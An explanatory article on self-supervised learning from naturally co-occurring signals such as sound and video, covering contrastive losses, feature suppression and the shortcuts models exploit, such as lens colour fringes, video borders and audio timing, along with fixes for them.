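# Naturally co-occurring signals as supervision, and the shortcuts models find in them

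## How signals that occur together can replace labels

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model without human labels. In ordinary supervised training, people attach an answer to every example ("cow", "dog", "truck") and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Labelling is slow and expensive, and nobody has labelled most of the world's recordings and pictures. A self-supervised method takes its answers from the data instead. Many such methods rely on natural signals, meaning data that already comes with other data, such as the sound of a video or the caption under a photograph. Each half of such a pair can serve as the label for the other. However, a model can often find the right partner through an incidental detail that both halves share, and then it learns little else.

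### A cow and its moo

A camera films a cow while a microphone records a moo, and neither recording is labeled "cow". If a sound network has begun to separate moos from barks, even roughly, the group it assigns to the soundtrack can serve as a label for the picture. An image network can label the sound in the same way, and the two networks can improve in turns.

Virginia de Sa (1994), in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data*, used this example to introduce what she called a self-supervised classifier. She trained two simple classifiers, one for each sense, to minimise the share of pairs to which they assigned different classes. Measuring this disagreement requires no labels, and de Sa argued that minimising it comes close to minimising each classifier's real error rate. She tested the method on recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers. A first rough labelling got 60% of the vowels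 right. Minimising disagreement raised that to about 76%, compared with 80% for a related algorithm trained on true labels.

Accuracy reached 79% when de Sa paired different vowels across the two channels, so that every [a] in one came with, say, an [i] in the other. Vowels that sound alike in one channel then tended to have partners that were easy to tell apart, which made the labels derived from the other channel more reliable. The demonstration was modest because both channels received vowel sounds from the same collection, so it didn't combine hearing with sight, and because she measured accuracy on the training data.

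Minimizing disagreement also has a trivial solution, since two classifiers that answer "cow" to everything never disagree. De Sa specified that the goal is a non-trivial minimum. Many later methods rule out the trivial solution by training the model to distinguish an input's true partner from wrong ones.

### The vocabulary

A modality is a kind of data, such as images, sound, text or depth readings. Self-supervision can work with a single modality. *A survey on Self Supervised learning approaches for improving Multimodal representation learning* (Goyal, 2022) describes the general technique as predicting a hidden part of the input from a visible part. The usual example is predicting a hidden word from the rest of its sentence. In cross-modal self-supervision, one modality provides the training targets for another, so the sound of a moo can take the place of a label on an image of a cow.

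Weak labels differ from co-occurring signals, although people often mention them together. A weak label is an easily obtained but error-prone answer to the question the designers care about. For example, a program might tag a video "cow" because the word appears in the title. Unlike a moo in the soundtrack, that tag names a category. A caption serves as a weak label if someone extracts a category from it, and as a co-occurring signal if the model learns to match the whole text to its picture.

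A pretext task is one whose answers come from the data itself, and which designers set so that a model learns something useful by solving it. In audio-visual correspondence, for instance, the model decides whether a picture and a sound, such as a cow and a moo, belong together. Designers rarely want these matches for their own sake. After training, they keep the representation, the list of numbers into which the network turns an input. They reuse it for downstream tasks such as recognising animals, often by training a small classifier on it with a few labelled examples.

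The target is what the designers want the model to learn or do. A proxy is an easy-to-obtain signal that replaces the target in training or evaluation. In the cow example, the target might be a representation that separates animals by species, and the proxy is success at matching.

### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss is a training objective that rewards picking the true partner of an item from a batch of wrong ones. The form in common use, InfoNCE, goes back to 2018 and van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For a batch of N pairs it reads:

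loss = average over i of −log [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/t) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/t) ]

Here aᵢ is the representation, a list of numbers, of the i-th item in one modality, such as a picture, and bᵢ is the representation of its true partner, such as a sound. The index j runs over all N sounds in the batch, including the true one. The function s measures the similarity of two representations, usually as the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. The temperature t, a positive number, sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The exponential, exp, makes every term positive, so the fraction is a probability, the true partner's share among all the candidates. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

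Take three pairs and a temperature of 0.2. The middle columns give the similarity of each picture to each sound.

| Picture | Moo | Bark | Rain | Probability of true partner | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Wet street | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Dividing the cow's similarities by the temperature of 0.2 gives 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0, so the cow's probability is 54.6/63.0, or 0.87. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.87, which is 0.14. The average of the three penalties is 0.31, and most of it comes from the dog, whose picture is as close to the moo as to the bark. Training would therefore mostly push the dog's picture towards the bark and away from the moo. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give the cow a probability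 of 0.98.

A network that turns every input into the same list of numbers gives each sound a probability of one third, so its loss is log 3, or 1.10, the same as random guessing. This loss therefore penalizes the constant output that de Sa's objective allowed.

### What else the two signals share

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) is the classic analysis of when two signals can supervise each other. Its example is a web page with two views: the words on the page and the words in the links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page, given enough labels, and that the two views are independent given the target. Once a page is known to be a course home page, for example, the words in the links should give no further information about which words the page contains.

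They proved that, under that condition, a weak initial rule on one view is enough to learn the target from unlabelled pairs alone, as long as the rule is usefully better than chance. The type of classifier must also be learnable from randomly corrupted labels, because the proof treats the weak rule's guesses as noisy labels for the other view. Suppose a sound network detects a moo in 60% of the clips with cows and, wrongly, in 30% of the clips without. It then mislabels 40% of the clips with cows and 30% of the rest. The proof requires those two rates to add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.7. Because of the independence condition, the mistakes don't depend on how a particular cow looks, so they average out with enough clips.

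The condition fails when the sound network's mistakes are linked to something visible in the picture. For example, if the sound network misses cows whenever the wind blows, and wind also flattens the grass, the picture network can learn that flattened grass means no cow. Training on more clips will only reinforce this error.

Blum and Mitchell first call their condition somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write the page and the links to it, but then add that their theorem can be read as showing why it is not so plausible. Co-training still reduced errors. With 12 labelled pages, ordinary training gave an error rate of 11.1%, and adding unlabelled pages through co-training lowered it to 5.0%. An approximate version of the condition may therefore be enough in practice, though this was one dataset and one category.

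The contrastive loss rewards a model for using any extra detail that a picture and its sound share. If a batch contains two cows whose pictures and sounds have only the species in common, no model can tell which moo belongs to which cow, and the loss for each cow cannot on average fall below log 2. Any other shared detail lets the model lower the loss, such as a particular field, or a tint in the camera's lens that always occurs with the same hum in its microphone. Some of these details are useful and some are not, but the loss has no term that separates them.

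Recent theory describes this using mutual information, the amount that one signal reveals about another. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) splits each modality into a shared part and a part unique to it, assumes that all the parts are independent, and proves that the mutual information depends only on the shared part. Under this assumption, contrastive training does not reward the model for keeping information that only one modality carries, even if it might be useful later. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, the most pointed critique of the field is that real cross-modal information and statistical shortcuts both raise the same mutual-information objective.

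### Fifteen bits

A model can pick out the right partner in a batch of N pairs from log₂ N bits of incidental detail, without any information about what the recordings show. This works if both halves of each pair carry the same code and no other pair in the batch has it. A code of k bits, or k yes-or-no answers, can take 2ᵏ values, so log₂ N bits are enough to give every pair its own code. For a batch of 32,768, the size OpenAI used for its image-and-caption model CLIP, that is exactly 15 bits.

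This is very little information. A clock reading that both recordings reveal to the nearest second carries about 15 bits over a nine-hour session. Real details will not separate the pairs so neatly. If the codes are random, a given pair will on average share its 15-bit code with one other pair in the batch, and the model has to guess among the matches. Still, a model that only matches codes could reduce the loss from 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768, to just under 0.6. Another five bits would remove nearly all of the remaining loss.

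The same limit appears in the theory of the loss. According to *Contrastive Multiview Coding*, the information shared by two representations is at least log k minus the contrastive loss, where k is the number of candidates. Song and Ermon point out in *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* that this kind of estimate can't exceed log k. A perfect score on a batch of 32,768 candidates therefore shows that the representations share at least 15 bits, but not whether those bits describe the cow or the clock.

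Chen, Luo and Li (2020) ran a very similar test in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that pairs two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of one picture. To each picture they added extra channels of random bits, identical in both copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fewer than 15 added bits led to a representation that did not use the colour channels at all. The true number is lower still, since random codes sometimes coincide. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not help. Each additional bit requires doubling the batch size, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion examples. In the same test on handwritten digits, performance fell much less for a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input rather than only distinguish it from other examples.

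A visible mark does the same damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, put a different random patch in the corner of each picture, covering a ninth of its area. On STL-10, which has ten classes of photographs, the accuracy of a classifier on top of SimCLR's representation dropped from about 70% to 10%, which is chance. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of a picture, stayed at about 56%. In a companion run on CIFAR-10 with the patches, the SimCLR loss fell quickly to almost zero, so training would have looked excellent from the loss curve alone.

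In both experiments, the researchers deliberately added the shortcut. The results therefore show what contrastive training does when pairs share an easy cue, but they give little evidence of how often natural pairs contain one.

### Why the harder features go unlearned

This effect is called feature suppression. Several features of the input could each solve the task, but the model represents only some of them. This happens partly because training follows the slope of the loss. Once the model gives the true partner a probability close to 1 for every pair, that slope is close to zero, so training barely pushes the network to represent the shape of a cow.

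Better optimisation does not guarantee that a model will pick up every feature. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved this for an idealised case with unlimited wrong partners and uniformly distributed features, where a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards a given feature. They also trained 33 networks on artificial images that each had a colour, a shape and a texture. Networks with lower loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse. Harder wrong partners improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

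When several solutions have the same loss, something else must determine which one the model learns. Much of the literature points to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to arrive at simple rules before complicated ones. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in a linear model. They analysed the minimal-loss solution with the smallest weights, as a stand-in for the simple solutions that gradient descent favours. That solution suppresses features when the representation has too few dimensions. Even with enough dimensions, it suppresses them when the random alterations to the pictures preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. This suggests larger representations and better-chosen alterations as remedies.

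*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models how the amount of training data affects which features an ordinary supervised classifier learns. It treats learning as compression. Each rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits for every example it predicts imperfectly, and the learner ends up with the rule that has the lowest total. In an invented example, a grass detector takes 1,000 bits to describe and a cow detector takes 11,000, but the grass detector needs 0.1 more bits per example. The cow detector therefore has the lower total after 10,000/0.1 = 100,000 examples. In tests on handwritten digits with artificial colours and watermarks, neural networks switched between features along the path the theory predicts.

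So more data can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. If grass and cows always appear together in the data, the per-example difference is zero and the model never switches. The theory also implies that a very large dataset can justify learning a complicated cue that is peculiar to the places where people collected the data, while a model trained on a smaller dataset would not have learned that cue.

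*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) provides the best evidence that suppression happens with real cross-modal data, and not only with planted codes. Tonmoy added a large amount of speech to the training data of a model that matches sounds to text. The model's accuracy at spotting keywords rose by 76 points, but its accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion fell by 14 points. Tonmoy tried to correct this with 29,428 more clips whose captions mention emotion, but accuracy on emotion changed by less than a tenth of a point.

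Training on a quarter as many clips from another collection raised the emotion score from 21% to 51%. In that collection, actors speak the same twelve sentences in different emotional tones, so the model needs tone of voice to tell most of the clips apart. In the first collection, a caption like "a man yelling and ducks in the background" hints at an emotion, but the model can find the right clip from the ducks alone. To test this explanation, Tonmoy kept the first collection's audio and made its captions uniform except for emotion, which recovered 8.9 points. The study covers one model and relies mainly on one emotion test, but it tests the cause directly. It supports a fairly precise rule that a contrastive loss teaches an attribute only when the model cannot tell the right partner from the wrong ones without it.

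### Shortcuts, noise and wrong labels

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is largely responsible for making the word "shortcut" common in this sense. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In its taxonomy, only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts meet both conditions, but only the intended rule also works when the source changes. For example, a classifier that has seen cows almost exclusively on pasture may rely on the grass, so it will score well on new pictures of cows on pasture but fail on a cow at the beach.

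Animals also learn shortcuts, and one of the older names for the problem comes from Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for appearing to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, involuntary movements by the questioner, and that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

Training on paired signals has no human label to predict, so the definition of a shortcut needs a small adjustment. Here, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the training signal but is not the target, and that can fail when conditions change. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the target. For example, the ducks in Tonmoy's captions are a shortcut for a model that should recognise emotions, but useful information for one that should recognise scenes.

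A model can learn a shortcut even when every training pair is correct. For example, it may correctly match each moo to its cow by using the hum of the microphone. A wrong label is a false answer to a particular example, such as a clip that shows a horse while a cow moos off screen, and someone who inspects the clip can see the mistake and delete it. Inspecting the data for a shortcut may reveal no mistake. Shortcuts also differ from noise, which is random error, such as a passing lorry that drowns out the moo in one clip in twenty. Noise weakens the training signal without steering the model towards a different pattern, and Blum and Mitchell's proof shows how a learner can average it away.

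The usual check, testing on held-out clips from the same cameras, doesn't reveal this shortcut because those clips have the same hum, so the model will do well on them. Finding the shortcut requires either data from other cameras or an intervention test, in which someone removes or alters one suspected cue and measures how the model's output changes. In this case, the test would be to filter out the hum and compare the model's output before and after.

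## Predicting the layout of an image and the order of a video

Designers of pretext tasks first came across this kind of shortcut in a single modality, ordinary photographs. The layout of a photograph can provide supervision because the parts of a scene have a usual arrangement, and the order of a video can do the same because many events happen in only one direction. Neither requires manual labeling, since whoever cuts up the photograph or reverses the video knows what the original looked like.

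### Where the second patch belongs

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict where one small patch of a photograph lay relative to another. A program picks a 96-by-96-pixel patch, regardless of what it shows, and then a second patch from one of the eight neighbouring positions (above, below, left, right or one of the four diagonals). The network receives only the two patches and assigns a probability to each position. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

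The aim was to learn a representation that captures objects and their parts. Someone who recognises a cat's eye in one patch and the tip of an ear in the other knows that the ear goes on top, and the hope was that a network would have to learn something similar. Two identical copies of the network process one patch each, and only the last few layers combine the results, so the network has to do most of the recognising on each patch separately. It trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels.

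Doersch and colleagues took several precautions against easy solutions. They rejected the simpler task of spotting a patch from a different photograph, because comparing colours and lighting would solve it. If the two patches touched, the network could match a texture or pattern across the seam, so they left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch. A long line, such as a horizon, can still cross the gap and show which sides face each other. They also shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction, so that such lines no longer met exactly.

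### Colour fringes from the lens

The network learned another way to solve the task. To check what it had learned, the researchers compared patches with those in other photographs that had the most similar representations. A patch showing a car wheel should match other car wheels. But for some patches, the matches came from the same position in other photographs, regardless of what they showed.

The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends light of different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the picture. This leaves thin green and magenta fringes along edges, and their direction and width depend on the edge's position relative to the centre. A network that can detect the fringes can locate each patch relative to the lens, then compare the two locations to find the patches' relative position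 without recognising any objects.

To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the absolute position of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best tenth of the images its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the green–magenta differences, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321, so more than half of the advantage over guessing depended on those colours. The rest may not come from aberration, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph, and selecting the best tenth of the images makes any predictor look more accurate.

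The first fix, colour projection, is the operation used in that test. Write each pixel as a row of three numbers for red, green and blue, and let a = [−1, 2, −1] be the direction that runs from magenta to green. Multiplying every pixel by the matrix

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ)

removes the part of its colour that lies along a, where I is the identity matrix. Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Both are now grey, so the fringes lose their colour, while differences between red and blue survive. The second fix, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. With a single channel left, the network can't compare how far the channels have shifted.

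Both fixes gave similar results on object detection, the main downstream task. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test of finding and naming objects in photographs, a network without pre-training scored 39.8 out of 100. Pre-training on patches raised this to 45.7 with colour projection and 46.3 with colour dropping, while pre-training on ImageNet's human labels gave 54.2. Patches therefore improved the score by a little under half as much as labels did. These scores do not show how much the shortcut harmed detection, because both patch-trained networks had one of the fixes.

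With the fixes in place, the network placed 38.4% of patches correctly, about as well as people do. A low score on a pretext task can be a good sign, since a network that could use the fringes in every photograph to place patches would presumably have scored much higher and learned less.

Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017) pointed out in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* that colour dropping, one of these fixes, gives a network trouble learning colour patterns because it never sees colours side by side. They tested this on bird species, which people tell apart partly by such patterns. Instead of dropping channels, they blurred only the colour and left the brightness sharp, which smears the fringes but keeps the broad patches of colour. Accuracy on birds rose from 62.3% to 64.3%, and accuracy on car models rose by about half as much.

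Mundhenk and colleagues also doubted that random shifts help much, since a convolutional network can match two line segments even when they don't meet exactly. When they moved all the patches of a photograph together, which keeps the spacing fixed, accuracy rose slightly. To make the fringes unreliable without changing the colours, they turned half of the photographs upside down and required the network to identify which ones. A fringe that had indicated the upper left corner could then equally indicate the lower right corner of an inverted picture. This added 0.9 points on birds and 2.2 on cars, though training on inverted objects may account for some of the gain.

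### Forwards or backwards

The equivalent task for video, often called the arrow of time, is to decide whether a clip is running forwards or backwards. Milk pours out of a jug and not back into it, so a network that solves the task might learn some physics and something about how people act. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), who knew about the colour fringes, looked for similar problems in video. Their network received only optical flow, the apparent motion of each point from one frame to the next.

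On UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, the network was right 98% of the time. About 46% of these videos have black borders, and compression leaves the borders not quite black. The faint pattern in them changes over time differently in forward and backward playback. When Wei and colleagues set the borders to pure black, accuracy fell to 90%.

They then took the 1,000 clips on which the network was most confident and grouped them by their representations. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. If people filming zoom in more often than out, a clip that zooms out is probably running backwards. About 73% of the videos had significant camera motion. On a subset that software could stabilise, removing the motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%. Together, the two cues accounted for over 40% of the network's margin above chance, although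 their effects were measured on different sets of clips.

A third possible shortcut, video compression, turned out not to help this network. Common formats such as H.264 store many frames as changes from earlier ones, so the compression itself has a direction. Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots without this kind of compression, made copies compressed forwards and backwards, and trained and tested on every combination. Accuracy stayed between 58.1% and 59.1%. Compression can still leave a usable trace, as the borders show, and today's image encoders also pick up traces of cameras and compression.

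An intervention test only covers the cues that someone has thought of. In an extended version of the paper, Wei and colleagues add a control that does not require identifying cues in advance. They simulated billiard games in which they could turn friction and energy loss at collisions on or off. The network identified the direction of time in 97% of games with friction and 95% of games with energy loss. With neither, a game looks equally natural forwards and backwards, and accuracy was exactly 50%. Any hidden cue in the simulated videos would have raised that accuracy above chance. This control cannot be applied to videos from the web, because friction cannot be removed from them.

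After removing borders and stabilising the camera, Wei and colleagues trained networks on two larger video collections. Accuracy was 81% on clips from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the same as for people who saw equally short clips. On Kinetics, a collection of human actions, it was 79%, compared with 83% for people. Falling water and people walking were among the clearest cues. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other scored only 71% to 73%, so part of what each had learned was specific to its own collection.

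The benefit for later tasks was uneven. When the researchers trained the network to recognise actions in UCF101, it reached 79.3% accuracy from a random start and 84.1% after pre-training on ImageNet labels. Pre-training on the direction of time gave 86.3% with clips from UCF101 itself, 84.1% with Flickr and 79.4% with Kinetics, about the same as a random start. All three sets of video had been cleaned, so the borders can't explain the poor result with Kinetics.

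### Video models in 2025 and 2026

Current chatbots that accept video learn mostly from video paired with text, for which playback direction rarely matters. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested several of these chatbots on 212 three-second clips of events such as falls and explosions, each played in both directions. People were right 89.2% of the time. The best model without special settings, GPT-4.1, reached 60.1%, and GPT-5 reached 56.1%. Most models were biased towards answering "forward", and GPT-4o gave that answer for 87% of the clips. Giving GPT-4.1 every frame barely helped, and longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly worse.

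Such a weakness can go unnoticed because many video benchmarks don't depend on the order of events. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) tested eight benchmarks by shuffling or reversing the frames and asking a model the same questions. On several of them the model's score hardly fell, so those scores are weak evidence of whether a model follows the order of events.

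They also used reversed video as a training signal, rewarding a model for giving the expected answer to a clip and a different answer when the clip runs backwards. Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 51.6% to 72.6% at telling the direction of UCF101 clips, but its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained only about three points. The training clips for this task also came from UCF101, so black borders and camera motion could account for some of the improvement. On a second test, which used film scenes that studios had shown in reverse, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 50.0% to 69.1%. Compression cannot explain that gain. The studios reversed the scenes before the files were compressed, so traces of compression would indicate the wrong answer, though camera motion would still indicate the right one.

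Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, investigated where video models lose information about the direction of time. A typical system has an encoder that turns the video into numbers, a connector that condenses them, and a language model that answers. Han and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of several encoders, and the best identified the direction in 88.8% of Matta's clips, almost as often as people. Encoders that treat a video as separate pictures stayed at chance. InternVideo2, an encoder that processes motion, scored 81.1% before its developers trained it to match videos with text and 49.5% afterwards. As with emotion in Tonmoy's first collection, the model doesn't need the attribute for its training task, because it can usually match a caption such as "a man opens a door" to the right clip without using the direction of time.

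The connector was the other weak point. A common design that condenses the whole video into a fixed set of numbers left the language model at chance, while one that kept the frames in order let it score up to 95.1%. With more training data, the complete system reached 98.1% and improved by up to 6.0 points on another test of direction. So the poor results of 2025 did not reflect a fundamental limit. Still, Wei and colleagues also saw 98% before they removed the black borders, and the new system scored well above people, which is a good reason to repeat Wei and colleagues' tests.

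### Removing shortcuts automatically

Researchers found colour fringes, black borders and camera habits only because they were curious enough to look. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the search in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. Their idea is that if one network learns a cue quickly, a second network should be able to find and remove it easily.

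The second network, which they call a lens, receives each image first and returns a slightly altered copy. The main network then tries to solve the pretext task on the copy. It trains to reduce its error, while the lens trains to increase it. In the simplest version, the lens minimises

lens loss = −(pretext loss) + λ · (squared difference between the original and the copy)

Without the second term, the lens could just blank out the image. The number λ sets how heavily each change is penalized. When the penalty is high, the lens is limited to small changes that make the pretext task much harder, and these are likely to disrupt the easiest cues.

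A test with planted shortcuts also shows how much they can harm a representation. Minderer and colleagues used a pretext task of predicting how far a small photograph had been rotated, and a classifier on the resulting representation recognised objects with 81.8% accuracy. Adding a tiny arrow in the corner of each picture, which revealed the rotation, lowered accuracy to 17.8%, and the lens raised it back to 76.8%. An artificial colour shift, similar to chromatic aberration, lowered accuracy to 19.3%, and the lens raised it back to 73.5%.

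The improvements were much smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the usual manual precautions were already in place. The last two columns give the accuracy of a simple classifier on the trained representation.

| Pretext task | What the lens mainly altered | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell how far a picture is rotated | Text, watermarks, heads and feet of animals | 46.6% | 48.6% |
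| Match altered copies of a picture | Overall colour | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Locate a patch relative to another | Colour fringes at sharp edges | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Put nine shuffled patches in order | Colours towards the borders, edges in brightness | 37.2% | 40.9% |

For patch location, the lens detected the same fringes that had surprised Doersch and colleagues. It could replace colour dropping, but not a step that evens out the colours of whole patches. The squared-difference penalty is large when every pixel changes, so a cue that covers the whole picture can remain.

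The first row also shows the method's main limit, which is that the lens can alter useful features. Heads and feet make the rotation task easy because they reveal which way up an animal is, but a classifier of animals needs them too. In pictures of dogs, the lens altered the eyes and nose even when changes were penalized most heavily. The lens has no information about the downstream task, so it can't distinguish a useful feature, such as an eye, from a shortcut, such as a watermark. Minderer and colleagues therefore ran each image through the main network twice, with and without the lens, and joined the two representations for the downstream task. This keeps the useful features but also brings back the shortcuts, and which of them are used then depends on a classifier trained on labels.

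The lens did not improve the ImageNet accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive method, at any setting, apparently because SimCLR's designers had already chosen similar blurring and colour changes by hand. The average score over 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5. Most of the gain came from tasks that depend on the structure of a scene, while the score on natural photographs fell by about a point.

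## Matching sound to pictures

The patch and playback-direction tasks each use a single modality. A video with a soundtrack has two, and each can provide supervision for the other. In *Look, Listen and Learn*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) trained networks to decide whether a video frame and one second of sound belong together, a task they called audio-visual correspondence. A program creates true pairs by taking the frame and sound from the same moment of one video, and false pairs by taking them from two different videos. A network that recognises a violin in the frame and a barking dog in the sound can reject the pair. Because it receives only one frame, it can't match movements to sounds.

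Their first network, L³-Net, has one half for pictures and one for sound. Each half turns its input into 512 numbers, and a few more layers combine the two lists to decide whether the picture and sound match. After training on 400,000 unlabelled videos from Flickr, it judged 78% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In informal tests, people did only a few points better, since one frame and one second of sound give little context.

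The representations were good for their time. With a simple classifier on top, the sound half recognised 79.3% of recordings from 50 everyday categories, compared with 81.3% for people and 74.2% for the best earlier method, which had learned from two image networks trained on human labels. The picture half scored 32.3% on ImageNet, about the same as Doersch and colleagues' patch task, which scored 31.7%.

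### Reducing the match to one distance

L³-Net can't search for a sound that fits a picture, because nothing makes its two lists of numbers comparable. In *Objects that Sound* (2017), the same researchers replaced it with AVE-Net, which turns each input into 128 numbers and scales the list to length 1. The network then has to decide from one number, the distance between the two lists:

d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

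Here θ is the angle between the lists, so d is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they are opposite. A tiny final layer learns the distance above which a pair counts as false. The task doesn't require matching pairs to be close, so the network could equally learn to place them far apart. The researchers prevented this by starting the final layer with the right sign.

AVE-Net, trained on 263,000 clips of musical instruments, singing and tools, was 81.9% accurate on the matching task. This was barely above L³-Net's 80.8%, but its search results were much better. The table gives the quality of the top 30 results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores 0.407. The middle column shows L³-Net after a standard statistical method has aligned its two lists.

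| Search | L³-Net | L³-Net, lined up afterwards | AVE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to sounds | 0.418 | 0.531 | 0.561 |
| Sound to pictures | 0.385 | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Picture to pictures | 0.567 | 0.578 | 0.604 |
| Sound to sounds | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.665 |

AVE-Net can find similar pictures even though it never compared two pictures during training. It learned to place pictures of violins near the sound of violins, which also puts those pictures near each other. It scored 0.604 on this task, slightly above the 0.600 of a network trained on ImageNet's human labels, although ImageNet's categories may suit a collection of instruments less well.

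A third network, AVOL-Net, locates the object that makes the sound. It divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid, compares each of the 196 cells with the sound, and uses the best match as the score for the whole picture. The training task is unchanged, so nobody has to mark where the objects are. To test the network, the researchers marked the sounding instrument in 500 clips. The best-matching cell was on the instrument in 81.7% of them, compared with 57.2% for always choosing the centre of the picture.

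### The 0.04-second shortcut

The 81.9% is a corrected score. AVE-Net reached 87.6% in an earlier version, but the extra points came from how the program had cut the sound.

The videos ran at 25 frames per second, so a new frame began every 0.04 seconds. To make a true pair, the program picked a frame and cut one second of sound centred on it. The middle of that sound therefore always fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. To make a false pair, the program picked a frame from one video and one second of sound from anywhere in another. At 48,000 samples per second, 0.04 seconds contains 1,920 samples, so the middle of a randomly placed clip falls on a multiple of 0.04 seconds about once in 1,920 times.

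The timing of the sound is therefore enough to find the answer without the picture. A network that could read the timing perfectly would get about 99.97% of pairs right. AVE-Net stayed well below that, so the trace was probably faint or present in only some clips. Arandjelović and Zisserman suspected that it came from MPEG compression or from converting the sound to a common sampling rate, but they did not isolate the cause.

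They removed the shortcut without having to isolate it, by cutting the sound for false pairs at multiples of 0.04 seconds too, so that the timing no longer distinguished the two kinds of pair. Accuracy on the matching task fell by 5.7 points. Retrieval had been consistently 1 to 2% worse with the shortcut, a small drop compared with those caused by the planted arrows and colour shifts in Minderer and colleagues' tests. One plausible reason is that the network could match only some of the pairs by timing, so it still had to recognise instruments for the rest.

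Their earlier paper had avoided the problem by luck. For true pairs, it used any second of sound that overlapped the frame, which the researchers chose to get more training pairs. True and false clips could then both begin at any moment. This random misalignment can't be used when the task depends on exact timing, such as checking whether speech fits the lips in a suspected fake.

The contrastive loss removes this particular cue differently, by using the true partners of other items in the batch as wrong partners. The program has therefore cut every sound by the same rule.

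The researchers also added motion to AVE-Net's input, using either 25 frames or a single frame with ten frames of optical flow. This raised the task score but did not improve what they wanted to improve.

| Version of AVE-Net | Matching accuracy | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, all sounds cut by the same rule | 81.9% | 0.561 and 0.587 across modalities |
| One frame, false pairs cut anywhere | 87.6% | 1 to 2% worse |
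| 25 frames | 84.7% | No improvement |
| One frame with optical flow | 84.9% | 0.558 and 0.588 across modalities |

Their explanation is that changes in movement go with changes in sound, as when fingers move on a guitar, so the network can match the two without learning what a guitar looks like. They did not test this directly. Movement would be a legitimate cue for a model meant to detect whether sound and picture are in time, but this one was meant to recognise what makes the sound. Of the four versions, the one with the highest matching accuracy was the worst for search.

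### When a true pair does not match

A program that takes a frame and a sound from the same moment labels them a true pair, even though they often have little to do with each other. Arandjelović and Zisserman give the examples of narrators, people talking behind the camera, wind that drowns out everything else, and music added in editing, such as a soundtrack over someone shovelling snow. In the instrument collection, some videos play a song over its album cover. These mismatched pairs are false positives because the program labels them as matches.

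Some of these shortcuts have visible effects. In several of its failures, AVOL-Net highlighted sheet music or text on the screen instead of an instrument, probably because so many music videos show nothing else.

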